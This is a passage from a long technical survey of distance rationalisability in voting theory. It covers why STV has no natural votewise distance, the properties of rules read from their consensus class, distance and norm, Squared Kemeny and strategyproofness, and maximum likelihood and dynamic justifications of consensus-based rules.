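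Together these mean that f and t + r differ by less than t/k. Since k can be as large as we like, f = t + r. By the triangle inequality f is at most e + r, so e is at least t.

Elkind and colleagues then try to derive the opposite, that e is less than t, from an election with two voters, but that election shows only that e is less than t + r. Another election completes the proof. In it, k voters submit a>b>c, k submit b>c>a, k submit c>a>b, and one submits a>c>b. The candidates tie on the first 3k ballots, so the last ballot makes a the Borda winner. The total distance from the 3k ballots is 2kr to each of the three rankings they contain and k(t + e + f) to each of the other three. The second number is larger because r is at most t + e and less than f. When k is large, the closest unanimous ranking with a on top is therefore a>b>c, and the closest with c on top is c>a>b. The last ballot is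 at distance e from the first of these and t from the second, so a can win alone only if e is less than t, which contradicts the earlier result.

### Two elections that rule out STV

The most important negative result concerns STV. Let k voters rank a>b>c, k voters rank b>c>a, and one voter rank c>a>b, with k at least 2. STV eliminates c, the last voter's ballot passes to a, and a beats b by one vote. If the last voter submits c>b>a instead, her ballot passes to b, and b wins by one vote.

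The first case is U, with a distance between rankings that treats all candidates alike. As in the scoring-rule theorem, β₂ and β₃ are the distances needed to bring a candidate to the top from second and third place. With k = 4 and the sum as the norm, the scores are as follows.

| Last ballot | Score of a | Score of b | STV winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| c>a>b | 4β₃ + β₂ | 4β₂ + β₃ | a |
| c>b>a | 5β₃ | 5β₂ | b |

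For a to win the first election, β₃ must be smaller than β₂, but for b to win the second, β₂ must be smaller than β₃, so no distance can satisfy both conditions.

The same argument works for any norm that ignores the order of the entries and never falls when an entry rises, not only for the sum. In the first election, uniting behind a gives k zeros, k entries of β₃ and one of β₂, while uniting behind b gives k zeros, k entries of β₂ and one of β₃. If β₃ were at least β₂, the norm for a would be at least as large as the norm for b, and a could not win alone. The second election rules out the opposite case in the same way.

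The conflict arises because eight of the nine voters cast the same ballots in both elections, and their second and third choices favour b. The four a>b>c voters rank b second, while the four b>c>a voters rank a last. A votewise distance must take those positions into account in every election. STV ignores them here because a and b both reach the final round. Many supporters of STV like this property, because a voter who ranks a first can put b second without hurting a.

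The first election is enough for M. Candidates a and b both have k first places and need one more. Each can get it from a ballot that ranks her second or from one that ranks her third, so both have the same score, the smaller of β₂ and β₃, and they tie, whereas STV elects a alone.

S takes a little more work because the whole ranking matters. Using the letters from the Borda argument, the distances from each kind of ballot to a common ranking are as follows.

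| Common ranking | From a>b>c (k voters) | From b>c>a (k voters) | From c>a>b (last voter, first election) | From c>b>a (last voter, second election) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a>b>c | 0 | r | r | f |
| a>c>b | e | f | t | r |
| b>c>a | r | 0 | r | t |
| b>a>c | t | e | f | r |

In the first election, a>b>c and b>c>a are equally far from the ballots, so a can win alone only if a>c>b is closer than b>a>c. Both lists of distances contain k entries of e. The list for a>c>b also has k entries of f and one of t, while the list for b>a>c has k of t and one of f, so f must be smaller than t. It follows that in the second election a>b>c is at least as close as b>c>a, and a>c>b is at least as close as b>a>c. So b cannot win alone, although STV elects b.

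The class C needs no such argument, because STV is not compatible with it and so no distance of any kind will do.

Elkind and colleagues published the results for S and U in 2010 and added M in the 2015 article. All these results also hold for plurality with runoff, in which the two candidates with the most first places compete in a head-to-head vote. With three candidates, this is the same as STV. Elimination ties do not affect the results either, since neither election has any.

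### How much the result says about STV

The proofs rest on three conditions: the distance between rankings treats the candidates alike, the norm treats the voters alike, and the norm never falls when an entry rises. The last two are hard to object to, and all p-norms meet them. With U and the sum, even a distance that treats candidates differently cannot rationalise STV. If such a distance existed, we could average the distances it assigns over all the ways of renaming the candidates. The averages would depend only on a candidate's position and would still give the right winners, because STV itself treats candidates alike, so the same contradiction would follow. For the other cases Elkind and colleagues offer no proof, but they think such a rationale is unlikely to exist and would be unnatural if it did.

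Using a pseudodistance helped for veto but does not help here, because the proofs never require different rankings to be a positive distance apart.

Meskanen and Nurmi's rationalisation of STV with U still holds, but the theorem shows why it had to be complicated, since no distance that measures each ballot separately could produce the rule. Elkind and colleagues conclude that STV is distance rationalisable "in the weakest possible sense".

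That is a fair verdict on STV as a search for the nearest consensus, but it is weaker as a criticism of the rule. It covers only the four standard classes. If we instead count every profile in which STV has a single winner as a consensus, any votewise distance gives the right result in all of those profiles, though this assumes the answer. The verdict also depends on accepting that a reasonable distance must be votewise. Elkind and colleagues themselves ask in the draft whether votewise distances are the only natural ones, and suggest accepting some others. Counting the voters we have to add, which leads to Maximin, is easy to explain but not votewise, since the two profiles have different numbers of voters. Someone who accepts that distance cannot reject one for STV just because it is not votewise. The better objection is that nobody has found a simple distance for STV.

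### The undecided rules

The 2015 article leaves open whether Copeland, Slater, Maximin and Young's rule have votewise rationales. Their known rationales use distances based on comparing majority verdicts or on adding or removing voters, but a rule can have more than one rationale, as plurality does.

Two small elections settle the question for U and M, under the same three conditions as for STV.

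| Voters in the first election | Ballot | Voters in the second election |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | a>b>c | 1 |
| 1 | b>a>c | 2 |
| 1 | b>c>a | 0 |
| 1 | c>a>b | 0 |
| 0 | a>c>b | 1 |
| 0 | c>b>a | 1 |

In both elections, a and b each have two first places, two second places and one last place. Under U or M, a candidate's score depends only on how often she occupies each position, so a and b tie in both. But a is the Condorcet winner of the first election and b of the second, each beating both rivals by three votes to two. So no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner can have such a rationale with U or M. This applies to all four undecided rules and to Kemeny and Dodgson.

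This result does not cover S and C, the classes that work for Kemeny and Dodgson. Elkind and colleagues doubted that Young's rule has a votewise distance. Such distances suit rules that respond gradually as voters change their ballots, whereas Young's rule moves abruptly between groups of voters to find the largest one with a Condorcet winner. They also left open whether the full Bucklin rule has a votewise distance. The distance they knew for it closely resembles the one for Simplified Bucklin but is not votewise.

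## Reading a rule's properties from its parts, 2010–2026

The three parts of a votewise rationale (a consensus class, a distance between rankings and a norm) often reveal how a rule behaves. Elkind and colleagues studied five properties in particular:

- Anonymity: exchanging ballots between voters never changes the winners.
- Neutrality: renaming the candidates on every ballot renames the winners in the same way.
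- Consistency: two electorates with some winners in common elect exactly those winners when they vote together.
- Homogeneity: copying every ballot the same number of times never changes the winners.
- Monotonicity: moving a winner up on a ballot, and changing nothing else, never makes her lose.

Anonymity comes from the norm that combines the voters' distances. Reordering the voters in the same way in a profile and its nearest consensus profile only reorders the list of distances, so a norm that ignores order gives the same result. A norm that counted one voter's changes twice would in effect give that voter two votes.

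A votewise rule is neutral if the distance between rankings treats all candidates alike. A swap distance that gave half weight to every swap involving candidate a would favour a by shortening the distance to a consensus on a. Neutrality also requires a consensus class that treats candidates alike, and anonymity requires one that treats voters alike. All four standard classes do both. Elkind and colleagues leave open whether every neutral votewise rule can be rationalised with a neutral distance, and every anonymous one with a norm that ignores the order of the voters.

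### Why unanimity gives consistency

Any rule that combines the class U with a p-norm, for finite p, is consistent, whatever the distance between rankings. Let q₁(x) and q₂(x) be candidate x's scores in two separate electorates, each raised to the power p, and let q(x) be the same for both electorates together. Raising scores to the power p keeps their order and turns each score into a sum with one term per voter, so q(x) = q₁(x) + q₂(x).

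A profile of the combined electorate is unanimous for x exactly when both of its halves are. We can therefore look for the cheapest changes in each half separately, so

q(x) = q₁(x) + q₂(x).

If w wins in both electorates, no candidate has a lower total than w. Another candidate can equal that total only by equalling w in each electorate, and therefore winning in both. The winners of the combined electorate are therefore exactly the candidates who win in both.

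The proof fails for the maximum norm because the largest change in a combined electorate is not the sum of the largest changes in its two parts. Suppose one voter ranks a>b>c and another ranks b>a>c. Under the Threshold rule, which elects the candidate with the best worst position, a and b tie. A third voter who ranks a>b>c would elect a if she voted alone. Consistency therefore requires a to be the only winner when all three vote together, but a and b tie again because each is second on some ballot and never lower.

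For the other classes, the proof fails at the step that splits the combined profile into halves. The following two electorates show this for both Kemeny's rule and Dodgson's rule.

| Ballot | First electorate | Second electorate | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| a>b>c | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| b>a>c | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| a>c>b | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| c>b>a | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Kemeny scores of a and b | 2 and 2 | 8 and 10 | 13 and 12 |
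| Dodgson scores of a and b | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 |

Under both rules, a and b tie in the first electorate, a wins alone in the second, b wins alone when the two electorates vote together, and c never wins.

Kemeny's rule uses S, so all the voters must end up with the same ranking. The closest ranking with a on top is a>b>c in the first electorate and a>c>b in the second. When the electorates are combined, all eleven voters must end up with the same one, which raises the score of a from 2 + 8 = 10 to 13. The closest ranking with b on top is b>a>c in both electorates, so her combined score is the sum of her two scores.

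Under C, by contrast, the distance to consensus can be smaller for the combined electorate than for its parts. In the first electorate, b beats c by four votes to none, and in the second she loses to c by two to five. When the two are combined, b beats c by six to five and is the Condorcet winner. Under M, a surplus of first places in one electorate can likewise offset a shortage in the other.

### Two conditions for monotonicity

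With U or M, the two conditions in the scoring-rule theorem, neutrality and rank monotonicity, are enough to make the rule monotone. When a voter moves the winner up, the distance from that ballot to the nearest ballot ranking the winner first cannot rise. The other candidates keep their positions or drop by one, so their distances cannot fall. The winner therefore still wins under any norm that never falls when an entry rises.

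This argument does not carry over to S, where the cost of a ballot depends on the whole common ranking. For S, Elkind and colleagues use a stronger condition, relative monotonicity. Suppose a voter moves c up, which turns her ballot y into y′. For every ranking x with c on top and every ranking z with someone else on top, the condition requires

d(x, y) − d(x, y′) ≥ d(z, y) − d(z, y′).

The ballot must move towards x by at least as much as it moves towards z. If the norm is the sum, the total for c then falls by at least as much as the total for any rival, so the rule is monotone with either S or U.

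The swap distance meets this condition. If c moves up k places, the ballot gets exactly k swaps closer to any ranking with c on top. The old and new ballots are only k swaps apart, so by the triangle inequality the ballot cannot get more than k swaps closer to any other ranking.

Spearman's footrule, the total number of places that candidates move, fails it. In Elkind and colleagues' example, a voter ranking six candidates moves c from fourth place to third, past b.

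| Ranking | Footrule distance from the old ballot, d>e>b>c>f>g | From the new ballot, d>e>c>b>f>g |
|---|---|---|
| c>b>d>e>f>g | 8 | 8 |
| d>c>e>f>g>b | 8 | 6 |

The ballot is no closer to the ranking with c on top, because b has moved away from second place by as much as c has moved towards first. But its distance to a ranking with d on top has fallen by two.

The same failure can occur with only three candidates. If a voter changes a>c>b to a>b>c, the footrule distance to b>c>a stays at 4, while the distance to a>b>c falls from 2 to 0. Four voters made this change in the earlier election where gaining support made b lose under Litvak's rule. That rule combines the footrule with S. Combining the footrule with U gives the Borda rule, which is monotone because the weaker condition is enough for U.

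Elkind and colleagues offer no such condition for C. Dodgson's rule uses the swap distance but still violates monotonicity, and they doubt that any other distance would do better.

### Replacing unanimity with majority

Since the three parts are separate, we can design a new rule by changing one and keeping the other two. M-Borda, for example, replaces Borda's U with M. In the nine-voter election, a and c tied under M-Borda, and the Borda winner came last.

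The same change turns any scoring rule into an "M-scoring rule", which counts only a candidate's best ballots, just enough to form a majority. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2010), in *Homogeneity and Monotonicity of Distance-Rationalizable Voting Rules*, compare this to a professor who grades students on their best five assignments out of six. Leaving out the ballots that rank a candidate lowest also limits one kind of manipulation, because a voter who already ranks her lower than most others do cannot hurt her further by moving her to the bottom.

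However, homogeneity is lost. Suppose six voters rank five candidates as follows: b>a>d>e>c, a>b>d>e>c, c>b>a>e>d (two voters), c>d>a>e>b and d>a>b>e>c. A majority is four of the six voters, but seven of twelve if we copy every ballot once.

| Candidate | Swaps needed with six voters | Swaps needed with twelve |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 6 |
| b | 3 | 5 |
| c | 4 | 4 |
| d | 5 | 8 |
| e | 12 | 21 |

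Candidate b wins the first election and c the second. Candidate c has exactly half of the first places, so she is always one ballot short of a majority, however many times we copy the ballots. The ballot she needs ranks her last, so moving her to the top takes four swaps. Candidate b needs several changes of only a few swaps each, but the number of changes grows with the electorate.

This problem affects nearly all M-scoring rules. A theorem in the 2010 paper implies that plurality is the only homogeneous rule M can produce when there are three or more candidates, distances between individual votes are summed, and the distance used is a true distance that treats candidates alike.

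The 2010 paper also proposes translating any rationale with M into one with U by changing the norm, but this does not work. The new norm uses only the largest costs, from just over half the voters, whereas M requires the smallest. In the nine-voter election, the five largest swap costs add up to 10 for a, 5 for b and 9 for c, so b wins instead of a and c. Using the smallest costs does not produce a norm, because a long list with one positive entry would have length zero. Elkind and colleagues used the translation to extend their result about STV to M, but the direct proof in their 2015 article does not rely on it.

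### Replacing the sum with the maximum

With the maximum norm, homogeneity holds for S, U and M whatever the distance. Suppose we copy every ballot k times and find the nearest consensus profile that x wins. This profile has k parts, one for each copy of the electorate, and at least one part must be a consensus that x wins. Under M, for example, a candidate with more than half of all first places has more than half in at least one part. The largest change to a ballot in that part is no larger than the largest change overall, so copying the ballots cannot bring x closer to a consensus. It cannot take x further away either, because we can also copy the consensus profile nearest to the original ballots.

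The Condorcet class C cannot be split like this. Suppose four voters rank a>b>c, b>c>a, c>a>b and c>a>b, and four others rank c>b>a, a>c>b, b>a>c and c>a>b. Candidate c beats both a and b by five votes to three overall, but ties with b among the first four voters and with a among the second four. Elkind and colleagues constructed a distance that gives a non-homogeneous rule when combined with C and the maximum.

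Dodgson's rule, which uses C with the sum, is not homogeneous either. A candidate who ties with three rivals needs one more vote against each, which can take as few as three swaps however often we copy the ballots. A candidate who loses to one rival by four votes to two needs two more votes, three if we double the ballots and four if we triple them. Copying the ballots can therefore move the first candidate ahead of the second.

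Replacing the sum with the maximum in Dodgson's rule gives Dodgson∞. A candidate's score is the largest number of swaps made on any one ballot, so moving her up by the same amount on the other ballots does not raise it. This makes the score easy to compute. In each round, we move her up one place on every ballot that does not already rank her first, and we stop when she is the Condorcet winner. Her score is the number of rounds, which is at most m − 1 with m candidates. Identical ballots stay identical, so copying every ballot the same number of times leaves the scores unchanged and the rule is homogeneous.

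In the nine-voter election, b scores 0 and both a and c score 1, whereas under Dodgson's rule a and c score 2. The new rule's scores are very coarse, which is a serious drawback. With three candidates and an odd number of voters, all three tie whenever there is no Condorcet winner. After one round, x is still below y only on ballots that had y first and x last. Fewer than half the ballots had that order, or y would already be the Condorcet winner, so every candidate scores 1. Dodgson∞ therefore gives a three-way tie in the circular election that a won under Dodgson's rule.

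Elkind and colleagues describe rules with the maximum as approximations of the corresponding rules with the sum. For any of the four classes, any distance and any candidate x in an election with n voters,

score∞(x) ≤ score(x) ≤ n × score∞(x).

The guarantee holds because a sum of n non-negative numbers is at least as large as the largest of them and at most n times as large. Elkind and colleagues call it very weak. With 1,000 voters, a candidate with a Dodgson∞ score of 1 may need anywhere from one swap to 1,000. The guarantee also covers only scores, so the winners may differ. For Dodgson's rule, Elkind and colleagues cite a better approximation by Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues, which is also homogeneous and monotone. Its error factor depends on the number of candidates, which is usually much smaller than the number of voters.

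### How hard it can be to find a winner

There is a general limit on how hard votewise rules can be to compute. If x's score is at most t, a consensus profile within distance t proves it, and a computer can check that proof quickly if it can quickly compute the distance between two rankings. Deciding whether x's score is at most t is therefore in NP. If the distances are whole numbers of moderate size, as with swaps, and the norm is the sum, there are few enough possible scores to ask this question for every candidate and every t in a single batch, and the answers determine the winners.

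This puts all such rules, for all four consensus classes, in the same complexity class as Dodgson's and Kemeny's rules. Those two rules are among the hardest problems in that class, so this upper bound cannot be lowered for votewise rules in general.

Many of the rules are much easier to compute. With U or M and a distance that treats candidates alike, a computer only has to add up the distances for the separate ballots, sorting them first for M. If the number of candidates is small and fixed, S is manageable too, because a computer can try every ranking.

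The result for Dodgson∞ raised the possibility that using the maximum distance makes hard rules easy to compute in general. Elkind and colleagues thought this was unlikely to hold for every rule and asked about Kemeny∞, which chooses the ranking that minimises the largest swap distance to any ballot. Biedl and colleagues had already shown in 2009 that deciding whether some ranking is within a given swap distance of every ballot is NP-complete, so a fast method for finding the Kemeny∞ winner is unlikely to exist.

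### Squaring the distances

Kemeny proposed a second method in 1959 alongside the one that now carries his name. It minimises the sum of the squared swap distances, which corresponds to using S, the swap distance and the Euclidean norm. Kemeny called its result the mean of the rankings and the other method's result the median. Young and Levenglick dismissed the mean because it need not respect majorities, and it received little attention until Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, argued that not always following the majority can be an advantage.

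In the nine-voter election, Squared Kemeny selects b>a>c, whose squared distances sum to 18, whereas Kemeny's rule selects b>c>a, whose squared distances sum to 19. The four a>b>c voters are each at distance 2 from b>c>a, so they contribute 16 to its total. Moving a up to second place reduces their contribution to 4 but raises that of the other five voters from 3 to 14.

The difference is clearest with two opposing groups. Suppose a share w of the voters submits one ranking, the rest submit another, and the two rankings disagree on D pairs of candidates. A collective ranking that lies between them, at distance x from the first, has an average squared distance of

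w·x² + (1 − w)·(D − x)²,

which is smallest at x = (1 − w)·D. The result therefore agrees with each group on a share of the disputed pairs that matches the group's size, apart from rounding. Kemeny's rule simply adopts the larger group's ranking.

Lederer and colleagues consider cases such as a website that ranks hotels 70% by price and 30% by user ratings. In their example, the two lists disagree on ten pairs, and Squared Kemeny follows the price list on seven of them. They proved that Squared Kemeny is the only method that has this proportionality property for two rankings, treats candidates alike, lets a sufficiently large group outweigh any other, and satisfies a form of consistency for rankings. Young and Levenglick's defence of Kemeny's rule uses a majority condition instead of proportionality.

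The choice of norm reflects a view about how much influence a majority should have, and a proportional view is less suitable for electing one person. If 51 voters rank a>b>c and 49 rank b>c>a, the squared swap distances total 196 for a>b>c, 204 for b>c>a and 100 for b>a>c. The ranking b>a>c has the smallest total, so b wins even though a majority ranks a first.

Squared Kemeny also violates monotonicity if we use it to elect the top candidate. Suppose two voters rank a>b>c, two a>c>b, three c>a>b and six b>c>a. The best ranking is c>a>b, whose squared swap distances to the ballots sum to 34, while every ranking with a or b on top has a sum of at least 38. If the two a>c>b voters move c to first place, b>c>a wins with 28, and the best ranking with c on top has 29. This can happen because squaring the swap distance makes it lose relative monotonicity. Moving c up lowers each of the two ballots'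 squared distance to b>c>a by 5, from 3² to 2², but lowers the squared distance to c>a>b by only 1, from 1² to 0².

Finding the best ranking is again difficult. Lederer and colleagues proved that deciding whether any ranking keeps the sum of squares within a given limit is NP-complete even with four input rankings, though standard optimisation software handled up to 80 candidates reasonably quickly in tests with three to five rankings. The ordinary Kemeny ranking always has at most twice the smallest possible sum of squares, but it can order all but one pair of candidates differently from the Squared Kemeny ranking.

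### How much a voter can gain by lying

Squaring can also give voters a reason to exaggerate. In the nine-voter election, suppose one of the two b>c>a voters submits c>b>a instead. The total for b>a>c rises from 18 to 21, while the total for b>c>a rises from 19 to 20. The outcome becomes b>c>a, her true ranking. Under Kemeny's rule she would have had no reason to lie, because the honest result is already b>c>a.

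*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) studies whether voters can gain by misreporting their preferences when a method returns a ranking. A method is strategyproof in this sense if no voter can ever obtain a ranking closer to their own, in swap distance, by submitting a false one. With three candidates, Kemeny's rule is strategyproof if ties are broken suitably. Lederer proved that no strategyproof method can both treat voters alike and respect every unanimous preference between two candidates when there are five or more candidates and an even number of voters, or four candidates and a number of voters divisible by four.

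The proof starts from small cases, which a computer settled by showing that a logical formula has no solution. For two voters and five candidates, the formula has 227,880 variables and more than 59 million clauses. Further arguments extend the result to larger cases, and the proof assistant Isabelle has checked the whole theorem. The result does not hold for every odd number of voters, since suitable methods exist for four candidates with three or five voters.

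Since some manipulation is unavoidable, Lederer also measured how much a voter can gain by lying. He counted the pairs of candidates on which the outcome agrees with the voter's true ranking. The incentive ratio is the largest factor by which lying can increase this count in any election.

| Method | Incentive ratio with m candidates (m ≥ 4) | With ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rules such as Borda, used to produce a ranking | Unbounded | Unbounded |
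| Squared Kemeny | m(m−1)/2 | 45 |
| Kemeny | Between m(m−1)/2 − m and m(m−1)/2 | Between 35 and 45 |
| Minimal Compromise | m − 2 | 8 |

The ratio is unbounded for scoring rules because a voter who disagrees with the outcome on every pair can sometimes gain by lying. Such a voter cannot gain under Kemeny's rule or Squared Kemeny. The proof of the lower bound for Squared Kemeny uses two rankings that agree on only one pair and are almost tied for the win. With ten candidates, they are at distance 44. A voter whose true ranking is the second one can submit the reverse of the first. Her squared distance from the first then rises from 44² to 45², an increase of 89, while her squared distance from the second rises from 0 to 1. The second ranking can therefore win, and the number of pairs on which she agrees with the outcome rises from 1 to 45. Under Kemeny's rule, both distances rise by 1, so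 this lie achieves nothing and the lower bound needs a different construction.

These are worst cases, which require an almost exact tie and a voter who knows how everyone else is voting. They do not show how often such opportunities arise.

The Minimal Compromise rule orders candidates by their worst position on any ballot, the same criterion that the Threshold rule uses to elect a winner. Lederer proved that no method has a lower ratio among those that respect unanimous preferences and score candidates only by how often they appear in each position. The drawback of this resistance to lying is that a single voter can overrule 99 others even when everyone is honest, as under the Threshold rule.

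## Why the nearest consensus should win: error models and changing preferences, 2005–2012

In the nine-voter election, seven swaps would make b everyone's favourite. But nobody is going to make those swaps, so a supporter of a can reasonably ask why they should decide the election. In *A Dynamic Rationalization of Distance Rationalizability*, Boutilier and Procaccia (2012) raise the general objection that a consensus class and a distance identify the nearest consensus but do not measure how much society benefits from electing its winner.

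Researchers have offered two kinds of reason for preferring the nearest consensus. In the first, distance measures how improbable the ballots would be if a given candidate were really the best. In the second, which Boutilier and Procaccia propose, it measures what is lost while waiting for voters to come to support the winner.

### Ballots as noisy reports

Condorcet assumed that one answer is correct and that voters sometimes get it wrong. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, illustrates this with 100 people choosing between two options, a and b. Each person independently has a 60% chance of being right, and 55 vote for a. This result is about 58 times as probable if a is the better option as it is if b is, because each of the ten surplus votes multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and 1.5¹⁰ is about 58. Maximum likelihood estimation means choosing the hypothesis that makes the observed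 data most probable, which here is that a is better.

With more candidates, the hypothesis is a complete true ranking. Suppose that a voter judges each pair of candidates correctly with probability p, which is more than one half, and that these judgements are independent. Each additional mistake then multiplies the probability of a ballot by φ = (1 − p)/p. Some sets of judgements form a cycle and are not rankings at all, but excluding them raises the probability of every ranking by the same factor, whatever the truth is. If r is the true ranking, the probability of a ballot v is therefore

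P(v | r) = φ^d(v, r) / Z,

where d is the swap distance and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Such a formula is called a noise model. With three candidates and φ = 1/2, which corresponds to p = 2/3, a voter submits the true ranking with probability 8/21 (38%). Each of the two rankings one swap away has probability 4/21, each of the two rankings two swaps away has 2/21, and the complete reversal has 1/21.

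Because the ballots are independent, we can multiply their probabilities:

P(all ballots | r) = φ^(d(v₁, r) + … + d(vₙ, r)) / Zⁿ.

For every φ below 1, the most likely ranking is the one with the smallest total swap distance from the votes, which is Kemeny's ranking. To find it, we therefore do not need to know how reliable the voters are.

In the nine-voter election, b>c>a is a total of 11 swaps from the votes and a>b>c is 13. With φ = 1/2, each extra swap halves the likelihood, so b>c>a has four times the likelihood of a>b>c. If all six rankings were equally probable before the vote, the probability after it is 32/63 (51%) for b>c>a and 8/63 (13%) for a>b>c.

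### The best ranking and the best candidate

The candidate at the top of the most likely ranking is not always the most likely to be best. The probability that x is best is the sum of the probabilities of all rankings with x on top. In the nine-voter election, b is still the most likely to be best, with a probability of 76%, against 14% for a and 10% for c.

In the 21-voter election from Pacuit's slides, by contrast, the candidate most likely to be best depends on φ. The most likely ranking has C on top with a total of 41 swaps, and the most likely ranking with B on top has 42. C is the most likely to be best when φ = 1/2, but B, the Borda winner, overtakes C when φ is above about 0.82, which means that voters judge a pair correctly less than about 55% of the time.

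This is an instance of a general result of Young's, which *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) summarises. Kemeny's rule finds the most likely ranking at any noise level, but when there is enough noise, the Borda winner is the candidate most likely to be the best. When φ is close to 1, φᵗ is approximately 1 − (1 − φ)t, so candidates can be compared by the average total distance of the rankings that put each candidate x on top. That average is the sum of the number of swaps needed to bring x to the top of every ballot, which is the swap score behind the Borda rule, and the disagreement about the remaining candidates. Averaged over all orders of the remaining candidates, this disagreement is half of their pairs on each ballot, which is the same for every x.

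A simpler noise model gives Borda at every noise level. Suppose the truth consists only of a best candidate w, and each rival a voter ranks above w multiplies the probability of the ballot by φ. The likelihood of w is then proportional to φ raised to the total number of rivals ranked above w across all ballots, which is again the Borda swap score. In the nine-voter election, this number is 7 for b and 10 for a and c. With φ = 1/2, b's likelihood is 2³ = 8 times that of a or c.

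Conitzer and Sandholm's *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2005) uses a model of this kind for every scoring rule. If w is the best candidate, the probability of a ballot is proportional to 2 to the power of the points it gives w. Multiplying over the ballots gives a probability proportional to 2 to the power of w's total points, so the candidate with the most points is the most likely to be best.

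These models are less natural than the one for Kemeny's rule, and Elkind and colleagues doubt that they have a simple interpretation. A voter who recognises the best candidate is equally likely to put the others in any order, as if she could judge only the best candidate's quality. Under the model for plurality, a voter who fails to put the best candidate first is as likely to rank that candidate last as second.

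### Which rules can be estimates

Conitzer and Sandholm asked which common rules are maximum likelihood estimates under some noise model. Without restrictions on the model, every rule is one, because we can assign probability zero to every profile in which the rule elects someone other than the true best candidate and positive probability to all the others. This is as uninformative as the theorem that, for almost every rule, some distance rationalises it, since in both cases we have to run the rule before we can write down the model or the distance. Conitzer and Sandholm therefore required that voters' errors be independent and follow the same distribution.

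These two conditions exclude every rule that violates consistency. Suppose w is the most likely best candidate given one group's ballots, and also given another group's. The likelihood for the combined electorate is the product of the two groups' likelihoods, so w maximises that as well. A rule that elects w in both groups but not in the combined electorate therefore does not always elect the most likely best candidate.

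STV fails this test in an example with two groups of 13 voters.

| Ballot | First group | Second group | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| a>b>c | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| a>c>b | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| b>a>c | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| c>a>b | 3 | 6 | 9 |

In the first group, STV eliminates c, whose three votes pass to a, and a beats b by seven to six. In the second, b and c swap roles, so a wins again. In the combined electorate, a has eight first places against nine each for b and c, so STV eliminates a first.

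Bucklin, Copeland and Maximin fail in the same way. Berker and colleagues point out that very few rules could pass, because Young proved in 1975 that scoring rules are the only consistent rules that treat candidates alike and are continuous. Continuity roughly means that a large enough electorate outweighs any fixed group of voters.

Kemeny's rule also fails as a method for choosing a winner, as the eleven-voter election in the previous section shows. This does not contradict its success with rankings, because the rule is consistent when the outcome is a full ranking.

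Which rules qualify can therefore depend on whether the aim is to estimate a winner or a ranking. Conitzer and Sandholm concluded that STV does estimate a ranking, using a noise model in which some errors are far rarer than others. Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia (2009), in *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, showed that this works only if the number of voters has an upper limit. STV determines last place first. In the model, voters must therefore be so unlikely to rank the truly worst candidate first that one extra ballot doing so outweighs all the evidence about the other places. That evidence grows with the number of voters, so no fixed probability is small enough for every electorate.

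The same paper shows that a ranking method that treats candidates alike is a maximum likelihood estimate exactly when it gives each possible ranking a score from each ballot, adds up the scores and chooses the ranking with the best total. This looks very much like a votewise distance.

### When the two readings coincide

Elkind and colleagues worked out when a distance and a noise model are two descriptions of the same thing. The distance between profiles must be a sum over voters, because independent probabilities multiply and their logarithms add up. The consensus class must be S, because a noise model has one true ranking for everybody. Given such a rationale, with a distance that treats candidates alike, we can set

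P(v | r) = c·e^(−d(v, r)),

where c is a constant, and the nearest common ranking is then the most likely one. With the swap distance, this is the model for Kemeny's rule with φ = 1/e.

In the other direction, we can start from a noise model and take the negative logarithm of its probabilities. The result may not be a distance, because it can be asymmetric or violate the triangle inequality. For example, a noise model in which the probability falls with the square of the swap distance leads to Squared Kemeny, but squared swap distances violate the triangle inequality.

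Elkind and colleagues used these conditions to rank four rules.

| Rule | Estimates a ranking? | Votewise rationale? | Does one function do both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | Yes | With S | Yes |
| Plurality | Yes | With S, U or M | No |
| Borda | Yes | With U, not S | No |
| STV | Only with a limit on the number of voters | Not with S, U or C | No |

They consider Kemeny's rule the best of the four and plurality a close second, because plurality at least has a votewise distance with S. But that distance is the rotation distance, which makes a poor noise model. If the true ranking is a>b>c, a voter is e (about 2.7) times as likely to submit c>a>b, which puts the worst candidate on top, as b>a>c, which only swaps the best two.

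The order also depends on estimating a whole ranking. To estimate only the best candidate, we can replace S with U and let the probability of a ballot fall with its distance from the nearest ranking that has x on top. For any distance that treats candidates alike, the most likely best candidate is then the one closest to unanimity. The swap distance gives the noise model for Borda, and the discrete distance gives the one for plurality. Both rules now pass with a single function, while Kemeny's rule fails because it is not consistent as a way of choosing winners. The case for ranking Kemeny's rule above Borda is therefore much weaker if a club only needs a president.

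### What the probabilistic answer assumes

The argument applies only when there is a correct answer to estimate. Young gives the example of a central bank whose members agree on an inflation target and disagree only about whether they must raise interest rates to meet it. He accepts that many disagreements are about values instead, and for those he recommends Kemeny's ranking as a median, the best compromise between the voters' opinions. This makes the rule attractive in both cases, but the original objection still applies to disputes about values, because the median is the ranking with the smallest total distance from the voters' rankings and the noise model no longer explains why that distance matters.

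In an error model, anonymity (treating all voters equally) also assumes that they are equally reliable, although it looks like a fairness requirement when imposed on a distance. If two members of the central bank are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time, the best estimate gives each of the first two about 5.4 times as much weight as each of the others.

Independence matters just as much. Suppose the three c>b>a voters in the nine-voter election all copied the same review. Their ballots are then one piece of evidence instead of three. If we count that ballot once, a>b>c becomes the most likely ranking, with a total of 7, and b>c>a falls to third, with 9.

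### Waiting for voters to come round

Boutilier and Procaccia take literally the idea that voters move towards a consensus, without assuming that there is a correct answer. They model a society that repeatedly chooses a winner while its members' preferences change in response. The framework comes from David Parkes and Procaccia, who later published it as *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (2013).

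It is a Markov decision process, a standard model for making a series of decisions when each one affects what happens next. Here it has four parts:

- The state is the current profile.
- The action is the choice of a winner, so a voting rule is a complete plan of action.
- The reward in each period is the number of voters who currently rank the winner first. A reward one period later is worth only γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1.
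- After each choice, every voter who does not already rank the winner x first either moves to the nearest ranking that does or keeps her ballot. Voters move independently.

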